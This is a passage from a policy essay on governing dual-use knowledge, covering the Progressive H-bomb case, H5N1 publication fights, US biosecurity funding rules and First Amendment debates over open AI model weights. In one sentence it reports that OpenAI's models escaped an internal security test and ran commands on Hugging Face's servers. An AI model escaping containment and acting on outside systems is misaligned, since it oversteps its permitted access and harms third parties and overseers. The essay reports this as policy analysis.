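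The magazine went back to court in June, after its side found that two government reports on bomb design had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. The government admitted that one report revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He held that an official's mistake in declassifying the reports did not put them in the public domain, and that recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject were too speculative to count.

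The case ended because a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied the bomb as a hobby. Hansen had written to a senator, including a diagram and a list of key components, and copies of the letter reached several newspapers. According to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979), the government obtained an order against a Berkeley newspaper on a Saturday in September. The Madison *Press Connection* printed the letter the next day, and the government gave up both lawsuits on Monday. Administration sources said that Hansen's letter was more accurate than Morland's article. The magazine published the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

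No higher court ever ruled on Warren's reasoning, so the constitutional question is still open. Even if such injunctions are constitutional, they bind only particular people and are useful only while nobody else publishes the same thing. Republishing model weights only requires copying a file, whereas Hansen had to work out the physics himself.

### Directive 189

The United States adopted almost the opposite rule for research outside the nuclear field. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were collecting militarily useful science from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviets, but that little of it came through universities or open scientific communication.

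President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes industrial development, design and production, whose results companies and governments ordinarily keep to themselves.

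The directive makes classification the way to control federally funded research at universities and laboratories when national security requires it. Agencies must consider whether to classify a project before they fund it, and must review their grants periodically. They may not restrict unclassified research unless a statute provides for it.

The directive does not explain the choice of classification, but the advantages are fairly clear. Classification is a formal decision for which an identifiable official is responsible. A university that learns of it in advance can decline the grant. The rule also stops agencies from creating a vague middle category of research that is officially open but that scientists are discouraged from discussing. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2008 and again in a later memo, in which it promised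 no restrictions other than classification on conducting or reporting such research.

The directive has three weaknesses. Its exception for statutes leaves restricted data rules and export controls in place. Its definition of fundamental research is partly circular, because it covers research whose results are ordinarily published. A laboratory that withholds some results for safety may therefore lose the protection it would have had by publishing everything. The directive also lets officials choose only between secrecy and openness, which proved awkward when research that nobody had thought to classify produced a dangerous result.

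### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two laboratories funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been investigating whether it could evolve to do so more easily. They used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as humans do.

Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam genetically engineered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different kind of experiment with a hybrid virus. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain. This made the result more alarming and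 more useful, because it suggested what to look for in wild birds.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish neither in full. As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains, the board's members thought that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. They wanted the authors to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, and the government to give those details to researchers with a legitimate need.

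Fouchier objected that the scientists who most needed the details were those watching for outbreaks in countries with infected birds. If they found the mutations in the field, he argued, those countries could act aggressively to stamp out the outbreak. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* also describes him as sceptical about the terrorist threat because he thought terrorists had much easier options than modifying bird flu.

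The compromise of sharing the details only with a select group failed because nobody could find a way to run it. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, in dozens of countries, and then stop hundreds of recipients from passing the details on. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting of flu experts and health officials. Most of them thought the plan would be unworkable, and they called for full publication at a later date, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*.

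In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, but a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included.

The board could give advice but could not stop either paper. The journals had said they would cooperate if the details could reach legitimate scientists. By then the government had paid for the experiments, the viruses existed, and Fouchier had described the main result at a conference.

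### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government did have a legal instrument in European Union export rules, which require a licence to export listed "dual-use" items (those with both civil and military uses). The list included highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses and the technology for producing them, and emailing technical information outside the EU counted as exporting it. Nobody in Europe had ever needed a licence to submit a scientific manuscript until April 2012, when Dutch officials told Fouchier that he needed one to send his paper to *Science*, an American journal.

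Fouchier first threatened to ignore the order, which could have meant up to six years in prison. He then applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it the same month. Erasmus still challenged the requirement in court, relying on an exception in the rules for "basic scientific research", but Fouchier had weakened this argument by telling other audiences that his work would help prevent bird flu and develop vaccines.

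In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, mainly on the ground that states have a duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, but only because Erasmus had already received the licence and so no longer had a reason to sue. The appeals court did not decide whether the experiments were basic research or whether the government could require a licence.

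In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on Dutch biosecurity policy, said most people involved assumed that researchers still needed a licence. Formally, however, a scientist who published in a Dutch journal might not need one, even though foreigners could read the article within minutes. He thought it sounded a bit ridiculous to carry an export licence to a conference. The American rules on encryption had a similar problem, since they treated code in a book differently from code on a disk.

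Enemark thinks the Dutch government should have had a third option besides refusing the licence and allowing full publication. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", which would let scientists send their findings to selected recipients. This would revive the advisory board's 2011 compromise and give it a legal basis, but governments would still have to choose the recipients and keep the information from spreading beyond them.

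### From the paper to the grant

After this dispute, American policy focused more on which experiments to fund. In March 2012, the month of the board's second vote, the government told its agencies to check their research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions do much of this reviewing. In 2017, guidance called for a special review before the health department funded research that might create a germ with pandemic potential.

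In May 2024 the Biden administration combined these schemes into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The new rules, which universities had prepared for, never applied. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling his science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful.

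The science office missed its deadline. In September, Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, saying that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was published on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Under the new policy, federal agencies may not fund experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. Most of the outcomes, including greater transmissibility and the ability to infect new species, would have been familiar in 2012. A single national panel must review research that might produce one of them, to check that the work stays outside the ban. The new policy covers any biological agent, whereas the old one relied partly on a list of named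 germs.

Scientists must declare in writing whether their work falls into these categories before they apply for funding. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result, they must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

The policy requires much less of the finished paper. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. A funding agency can still require a scientist to warn journals before submitting a manuscript, and institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The recipients knew about these conditions when they accepted the money, so the conditions are easier to defend than an order to a journalist like Morland.

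Controlling research early is difficult because officials have to predict what an experiment will find, and van der Bruggen says that Fouchier's own team were surprised by their results. A broad rule meant to cover such surprises will also restrict a lot of harmless work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation worry that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion.

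The larger gap is in privately funded research. The government can attach conditions to its own grants, but the policy acknowledges that Congress would have to act before anyone could stop dangerous experiments nationwide. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. NIH (2026) is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules to cover more kinds of hazardous research, but these too would apply as a condition of its funding. A similar approach to AI would miss most of the leading developers, who pay for their training runs with private capital.

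As of early December 2026, the new system is still being set up. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension of funding continues until the guidance and the review panel are in place.

### Biological models and the data behind them

The ban in the 2026 policy does not cover developing software and AI models for biology, or even using them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or institution that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a research proposal includes plans to make such a design in a laboratory. The White House science office will also convene a group of officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

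This is a version of the knowledge-use split, with the design as knowledge and the living organism as use. It is reasonable as long as building the organism remains difficult. But Fouchier's team needed much of its expertise to find out which changes to make, and a sufficiently good model could supply some of that expertise to people who lack it.

Some developers have therefore restricted what their models learn. In 2025, the Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its training data included genomes from across the living world, but the developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As they intended, the model performed badly on those viruses. Other researchers then recovered some of the missing ability by fine-tuning it on the genomes of viruses that infect people. Developers of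 general language models filter dangerous material from their training text for similar reasons.

Leaving data out works better if outsiders cannot easily get it elsewhere, and most viral genomes have been in public databases for years. Scientists writing in *Science* in early 2026 therefore proposed concentrating on data that does not exist yet. They suggested "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay open. The tightest controls would apply to a small amount of new experimental data that links changes in a virus's genes to dangerous properties, such as how easily it spreads.

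Like the plan for the bird flu papers, this requires someone to decide who has a legitimate need. It may be easier to run, because the owners of a dataset can keep it on their own servers and let approved researchers use it there, whereas a manuscript has to be sent out. The owners would also need a rule about what those researchers may publish, since an open-weight model trained on the restricted data could reveal much of what the data shows.

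## The view that releasing weights is publishing, so only misuse should be regulated

Many lawyers, companies and campaigners think governments should treat a posted weights file like a textbook, letting anyone publish it and prosecuting people who use it to cause harm. Some argue that weights are speech, so the First Amendment limits what American officials can do about them. Others argue that open release does more good than harm and that restrictions would fail. These arguments are independent, since someone who doubts that weights are speech can still think it foolish to restrict them.

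### Paradis's argument from curation

In July 2024, a Supreme Court majority wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects the editorial judgments social media companies make when they moderate users' posts. Later that month, Michel Paradis, a partner at the law firm Steptoe who also lectures at Columbia Law School, made the constitutional argument by applying that reasoning to people who train models (*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, 2024).

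He begins by separating the inference code from the weights. The code is a set of instructions, and courts have usually let governments restrict instructions, such as those for making illegal drugs, under intermediate scrutiny. The weights are data, so he thinks the old precedents about code are a poor guide to them. His argument about the weights then runs as follows:

1. A language model's weights encode a body of speech, because its training data consists of things people wrote.
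2. People choose and arrange that body. Researchers make subtle judgments about which texts to include and how much each should count, so that the model represents the world in the way they want.
3. The law protects curated compilations of other people's speech. Copyright covers the selection and arrangement of items that nobody could copyright individually, and *NetChoice* treats a curated feed as expression even when algorithms do the curating.
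4. A law that limits the size, development or distribution of language models therefore restricts a protected compilation, and must pass strict scrutiny.

He makes this claim only for language models. A model of protein folding or of the game Go would get whatever protection scientific data gets.

The argument depends most on an assumption between its last two steps, that the weights are still a compilation after training. An anthology or a social media feed shows readers the texts selected for it, but weights do not show anyone the training texts, and users cannot recover most of them from the weights. Paradis recognizes this gap and asks his opponents at what point encoding speech in a model strips it of protection. He points out that nearly all electronic speech, including music on a CD, is unreadable until software decodes it. He admits that a model abstracts its data far more than a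 CD does, but sees nothing in current doctrine that makes this difference matter.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks encoding alone removes protection, but it doesn't show that training is only encoding. A CD player reproduces a recording that somebody decided to publish, while a model produces answers that nobody wrote or selected. Peter Salib, a law professor who favours regulating the most capable models, stresses that people can't specify or predict those answers in any detail. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*, however, says that language models embed human choices and values at every stage. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer can shape a model's general outlook without knowing what it will say about a specific topic such as nitrates.

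The comparison with editing therefore works better against some laws than others. Paradis gives the example of a model trained only on Fox News transcripts, which would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. He also describes how Chinese officials audit training data and test models' answers to make sure they express approved ideas. If an American legislature tried this, his reasoning would give a court strong grounds to strike the law down. His reasoning applies less clearly to a rule that restricts models because they are good at breaking into computers, since that is an ability and not a point of view.

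Even a court that accepted the whole comparison might not apply strict scrutiny, because the *NetChoice* majority did not decide which test applies to laws on algorithmic curation. In the New Jersey gun-file case, the Third Circuit has since doubted that every store of information is speech. A developer in that circuit would have to show what a particular release communicates.

Paradis would still allow a good deal of regulation. Laws on copyright, trade secrets, libel and obscenity would continue to apply to models, and he notes that the government has sometimes passed strict scrutiny in national security cases. He thinks lawmakers could restrict inference algorithms designed to behave unpredictably, and could forbid AI systems to generate instructions for murder-for-hire. But these measures would give the government little control over open weights. Restricting inference code would not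 single out dangerous models, because they can run on the same standard code as harmless ones. A ban on certain outputs has to be enforced against whoever is running the model.

Other lawyers are extending the idea of curation to ordinary software. In a student note for a Harvard law journal, Silva points out that developers now build programs mostly from other people's libraries, and says that forcing them to include approved code might be compelled editorial speech. The same argument could threaten both limits on release and rules requiring AI developers to build in safeguards.

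### Reading weights with software

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, had reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning a few months earlier, in March 2024 comments to the Commerce Department agency that was preparing advice for President Biden on open-weight models. CDT (2024) conceded that weights are not code, that they are closer to "a very complex machine-readable database", and that people cannot read them directly. It said this might matter because courts in earlier cases had relied on programmers' ability to read source code.

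However, people can "read" weights by running inference software, which produces a vast range of text and images. CDT therefore called weights "not only expressive but uniquely so". This argument relies on the public's right to receive information, which courts have recognised for books and films. Unlike Paradis's argument, it does not depend on how anyone chose the training data.

CDT warned that courts would probably treat a licensing requirement for publishing weights as a prior restraint, and would almost certainly reject it unless it had clear criteria, time limits and prompt access to a judge. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed because they lacked these safeguards. CDT also cited *Junger* as if the court had found the encryption controls unjustified, but the court sent that question back to the trial judge. The precedents are therefore somewhat less helpful than CDT suggested.

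### The search for a test case

The constitutional question became more urgent in June 2026, when an export-control directive from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers got Fable back on 1 July with extra restrictions on cybersecurity questions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, objected that "code is still speech" and that depriving the public of the best AI would make nobody safer.

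Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wanted people to argue in court that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. In an appeal reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026), he asked which facts would best demonstrate this and who outside the AI companies would have the right to sue. He dismissed the slogan "code is speech" as wishful thinking, but thought it should count for a lot that these are *language* models. He admitted that winning such cases would limit regulation, possibly including rules he might want, but he would accept this, partly because he prefers to regulate the companies rather than their models.

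Ball also had a stake in the outcome, because his new employer, OpenAI, would benefit from a ruling that protected frontier models. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported the job on 18 June, and he was due to start on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026).

The lawyer Preston Byrne has argued that a law controlling how people use language models regulates expression, because a user writes the prompts and receives the answers and is therefore both speaker and listener. If running a model is itself speech, the protection would extend far beyond publication, and separating knowledge from use would leave governments much less to regulate.

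Mowshowitz doubts that courts would go so far. He also predicts that if a government were forbidden to control how people use powerful models, it would stop companies from training them or stop people from obtaining them. This political forecast doesn't refute Byrne, but biology policy gives it some support. After officials failed to control what scientists published about bird flu, they focused on which experiments to fund.

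The lawsuits so far are a poor fit for what Ball wanted. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* describes a suit by Legion, a startup that said losing Fable 5 was disrupting its business. In a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, EFF's *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices for Claude, including its safeguards. A ruling that accepted this argument would support Paradis's claim that training involves editorial judgment. But both disputes are about hosted models, and a judge could decide either without addressing downloadable weights.

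### The practical case for open release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the best-known recent defence of open weights, does not mention free speech. It is an open letter from a large group of companies, released on 24 July 2026 in reply to the Trump administration, which was considering limits on open-weight models after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong one called Kimi K3.

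The signatories' first argument is about access and competition. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying for the best hosted model every time. They can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can lock them in. CDT had cited a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. This estimate, too, is about software and may not apply to models.

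Supporters of this view also argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. CDT added that companies running their own platforms have sometimes obstructed outside researchers. Someone who downloads the weights does not need the developer's permission to test them.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, answers people worried about the danger of open models by arguing that defenders need good models too. He writes that a subscription costing $200 a month cannot protect billions of devices, but cheap models running locally could spot phishing messages and review security logs on that scale. He sees this as one reason the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published the automated security tools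 from its AI competition as open source.

Mowshowitz replies that giving attackers and defenders the same model is a bad outcome, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing their systems. He thinks defenders need a better model, and need it first. Defenders may currently have one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Organisations with access to the closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws. The argument from defence is therefore stronger for releasing a model somewhat behind the best than for releasing the best one immediately.

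The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that closed models are not safe by default either. Stout cites OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from an internal security test and run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The incident shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee safety. But OpenAI still controlled its models afterwards and could change them, which no developer can do with copies on other people's computers.

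The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Model Panic* that restrictions would also achieve little. It describes how people matched an ability of the restricted Mythos model by coordinating several agents on a shared task. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so an American ban on releases would leave them available. This is a good argument against the United States acting alone, but it does not show that releasing weights is the same as publishing a book.

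### Who gains from open weights

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories by 2 August, and many of them make money when good models are free. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks charge for running open models. Meta and Mistral release models of their own. Many of the smaller signatories build products on models and want those models to be cheap. Stout, who supports open weights, calls this a familiar strategy of making one product a commodity to increase demand for the product you sell.

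The position of companies that mainly sell closed models is harder to interpret. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies shared a position at odds with advocates of open models. According to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), OpenAI and Google had not signed the letter when it appeared, but did so days later, after their absence had become news. Anthropic did not sign. It had never released an open-weight model, and restrictions would hurt its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can no longer revoke access or update safeguards once they release a model's weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says that greater scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition.

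Ball, by then working at OpenAI, argued in July that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. He argued that a world dominated by them ends with the state providing AI, or "full AI communism". Stout replied that private companies have supplied free software profitably for decades. The free operating system Linux, for example, became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Ball's criticism is compatible with his appeal in June, since he can think open weights are bad for the industry but protected by the Constitution.

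Both sides have money at stake, so their motives do little to show which is right. Frank makes a similar case about startups and security research in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, written for the Wilson Center, a policy institute that doesn't sell chips or models.

### A trade over antitrust law

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants the government to actively encourage open releases. The leading AI companies want to work together on security threats such as Chinese firms copying their models, and have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation of this kind. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,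 call the companies' request a ruse.

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed that companies accepting antitrust protection be required to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation. It argued that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

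Requiring an evaluation treats weights very differently from a textbook, which nobody has to test before printing. But the evaluation would be a condition of receiving antitrust protection, not of publishing. A company that did not want the protection could release or withhold its weights, as it can now. The government attaches conditions to biology grants in much the same way, which makes the plan easier to defend in court than a general licensing rule. Because the plan is voluntary, though, a company determined to release a dangerous model could decline the protection.

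### Relying on laws against misuse

If governments don't restrict the release of weights, they have to deal with harm in other ways. CDT suggests prosecuting people who use models to commit crimes, and companies that market models for illegal purposes. Existing laws against discrimination in housing, lending and employment would apply to anyone who used a model to make decisions in those areas. Governments could also strengthen defences at points an attacker must get past, such as DNA laboratories. This approach appeals because officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous, since a crime such as fraud is illegal whatever tool is used.

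Stout summarises his approach as "Police the API, Not the Model". A company that runs a hosted model sees new accounts, payments and patterns of requests, so it can often stop abuse more easily than anyone else. He applies this to the White House's accusation that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by copying Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot's alleged wrongdoing, using disguised accounts and export-controlled chips to build K3, happened before it released K3's weights.

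That is persuasive about copying, but it doesn't address the harder case of people who run downloaded weights on their own computers, where there is no API for anyone to police. The largest open models need specialised hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies that could watch for abuse, but smaller models can run on a laptop. Regulating only misuse therefore depends on how much control remains after a release, which is an empirical question.

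Free-speech claims may also weaken the laws meant to deal with harm. Companies sued over chatbots that allegedly encouraged a suicide or helped to plan a shooting have invoked the First Amendment in their defence, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights*. One case ended in a settlement and another is at an early stage. A woman whose husband died in the attack at Florida State University is asking a federal court to reject that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Prosecutors can still charge the attacker whatever the court decides. But if developers are free to publish because the law will deal with the consequences, it matters whether anyone besides the attacker can be held liable.

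### Harms too large to punish afterwards

Punishment works best on people who expect to be caught and care what happens to them. Compensation requires a defendant with enough money and a loss that money can repair. Neither is much use against someone willing to start a pandemic. Salib thinks frontier models pose catastrophic risks of this kind, and that avoiding those risks requires regulating the models themselves.

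Defenders of open release can reply that the law can act before a disaster happens, because attempts and conspiracies are already crimes, and so is possessing certain germs for use as weapons. This reply works much better for biological weapons, which take months of laboratory work, than for hacking, which takes only a computer.

Supporters of this view can also ask for proof that open models add to the danger. In 2024 CDT found no good evidence that they materially increased the risk from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and cited a study by Microsoft and OpenAI in which hackers used language models mainly as a productivity tool. That evidence is badly out of date for hacking, as OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face shows. CDT also said that a future open model might cross a threshold of serious risk, and urged the government to build the capacity to detect when one does.

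The more careful holders of this view therefore accept that some release might one day justify a restriction. CDT left that possibility open, and Paradis thinks a law can survive strict scrutiny if it is narrow enough and the danger is grave. They disagree with supporters of regulation largely about who has to prove what, and when. The July signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for ordinary fraud, because the authorities can learn from the first cases, but for a catastrophe it would mean waiting until one had happened, unless tests of a model's abilities before release also count as a demonstration.

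### Video games and the file on the disc

Supporters of constitutional protection often compare AI to video games. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* uses the case to show how little a work needs to qualify as speech. A game communicates ideas through its characters, dialogue and plot, and through features specific to games, such as the player's control over what happens. Players also can't read the files on a game disc until a console or computer runs them.

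But the Court protected games for what players see and hear. California restricted sales of the disc to keep on-screen violence from children. If a state instead banned a disc because it contained a program that damaged other people's computers, the quality of the story would not help the seller much. A law against models that express certain opinions would resemble the one in *Brown*, while a law against models that can break into a bank would be closer to the ban on DVD-unlocking software that the court upheld in *Corley*.

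Defenders reasonably answer that a model cannot be divided so neatly. The weights that help someone attack a bank can also write poems and explain tax forms, whereas the software in *Corley* did only one thing. Banning the file would block the harmless uses too. Under intermediate scrutiny, a hosted version of the same model would help the government's case, because people would still have access to those uses.

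## The view that weights are machinery, so releasing them is a use

Another group of lawyers would keep the distinction between knowledge and use, and treat releasing weights as a use that can be regulated. Papers about AI and the code that engineers write would stay as free from regulation as a chemistry textbook, but posting a trained model would count as supplying a machine. A law on releases would then usually need only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, like most laws on products.

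### What people do with weights

Rozenshtein, a Minnesota law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, made this argument in April 2024 in reply to CDT and its allies. He accepts that code can be speech but thinks the encryption cases established only that, so a court still has to ask what the particular code is for. He would protect code when its role in communicating ideas outweighs its role in making something happen. The less sharing a file resembles people talking, writing or exchanging notation such as equations, the weaker its claim to protection. He admits this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line.

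He thinks weights are clearly functional. People mostly send them so that a computer can run the model, and rarely to express an idea. It would also be hard to communicate through weights, since even experts can't read them.

Rozenshtein slightly oversimplifies the precedents. He says courts have wisely avoided treating object code as protected expression since Judge Patel did so in *Bernstein*. But the *Corley* court accepted that object code can be speech too, depending on who is communicating with whom. As Krause explains in the New Jersey gun-file case, under that approach code is never speech when a programmer uses it to instruct a computer, sometimes speech when it reaches an ordinary user, and presumably speech when a programmer sends it to a colleague who can understand it.

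When weights are posted on a public website, a hobbyist can download the file to get a chatbot, a company can build the same file into a product, and a researcher can study how it works. Rozenshtein would classify the file by its main use, which is running the model. Krause's approach would probably lead to the same result for most releases, but a researcher could still try to show that a particular release was a message to colleagues.

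Her opinion also supports this view where she points out that laws against distributing computer viruses and ransomware aren't automatically unconstitutional, even though programmers write both. A manufacturer whose product causes damage because of faulty code has no absolute free-speech defence either.

### Kerr's padlock

Defenders of open release can reply that a model's weights tell people how that model works. Orin Kerr answered a similar argument about 25 years ago when he criticised *Junger*, in which the court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

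Kerr imagined someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The designer could write a description, but the other person would learn much more by handling the padlock and taking it apart. By the *Junger* court's reasoning, the padlock is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. But the same is true of every object and every act, because each is a good source of information about itself. If that were enough for protection, the First Amendment would cover everything, and courts could no longer distinguish speech from conduct.

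Kerr's padlock example fits weights well. A developer who posts a model for others to examine is like someone handing over a padlock, and people can learn a lot from an object that isn't speech. However, people can learn only about padlocks from a padlock, while a language model will answer questions about chemistry, tax law and the French Revolution. CDT based its claim that weights are expressive on those answers, which Kerr's example doesn't address.

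The example also doesn't specify why the government is acting. A ban on padlocks that break too easily would have nothing to do with ideas, but a ban meant to stop people from learning how locks work would target the information itself. Similarly, a law that kept weights from researchers to stop them discovering a model's political bias should worry a court more than a law meant to keep hacking tools from criminals.

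### A file without an author

Rozenshtein developed the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, soon after the California senate passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, and critics called it censorship. The three scholars reply that weights have neither an author nor an audience, because a training process sets the numbers and nobody can read them. They think weights fail both parts of the Supreme Court's test for whether conduct communicates, which asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether viewers would probably understand it.

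The claim about authorship is weaker than it looks, because a photograph is the photographer's expression even though the photographer doesn't choose the colour of each pixel. A better reason to treat weights differently is that a photographer can look at the whole picture before publishing it and decide whether it conveys what they want, while developers can only test a model on a sample of questions.

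### Whose words the answers are

Whether the answers are anyone's speech is a separate question, on which Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, has the fullest argument. Salib, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, looks for a speaker behind the answers and finds none with a right to free speech:

- The model has no constitutional rights.
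- The developer built a system that can say almost anything, including things its engineers don't know or would reject. The Lawfare article gives the examples of ChatGPT describing the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm and naming Paul as the best Beatle.
- The user asked a question to get something other than their own thoughts back.
- The company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and none of them said it either.

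Salib compares developers to parents, who are not speaking when their children speak. But he doesn't conclude that the government can censor models freely. The First Amendment also protects, though less strongly, things that help people speak or learn, such as theatres, radio waves and the chance to hear foreigners who have no American speech rights. He argues that models belong in this group because people listen to them and use them to write. Laws that restrict such things usually face intermediate scrutiny or an even easier test.

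Salib knew he was arguing against most scholars on the subject. Some of them attribute a model's answers to its developer and others to its user. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, expects most current proposals to fail strict scrutiny, including bans on AI companions for minors and on AI systems giving expert advice. A German court took a position closer to Salib's when it held Google liable for false information in its AI search summaries. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the court called the text "the result of an algorithm" and not the expression of anyone's conviction. German law has no First Amendment, so the ruling doesn't indicate what an American court would do.

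Barthold's examples are rules about what a model may say to people, not about who may have a copy of it. A judge could therefore accept his view of outputs and still let a government restrict the release of weights. Trevino and Nikolich make this distinction in their April 2026 conference paper. They argue that people don't use weights to communicate, and they think this position is compatible with protecting people's right to receive a model's outputs.

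They also say their view agrees with security research that treats weights as valuable assets at risk of theft or misuse. This adds little to the legal argument, since an unpublished novel can be worth stealing too. The point about use is much stronger, because most people who want a set of weights want it for what it can do.

### Decoding a message or producing one

Paradis wrote his July 2024 article partly in reply to these scholars. He compares weights to a CD, which nobody can hear until a machine decodes it, to argue that weights can be speech even though people can't read them. He adds that the Supreme Court has never limited strict scrutiny to speech that conveys a distinct idea. A law restricting a tune, which has no literal meaning, must pass the same test as a law restricting the lyrics.

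He is right that unreadability is not enough. If it were, a government could ban an e-book file because customers can't read the ones and zeros. But running a model is different from playing a CD, so his comparison doesn't show that weights should be treated like CDs.

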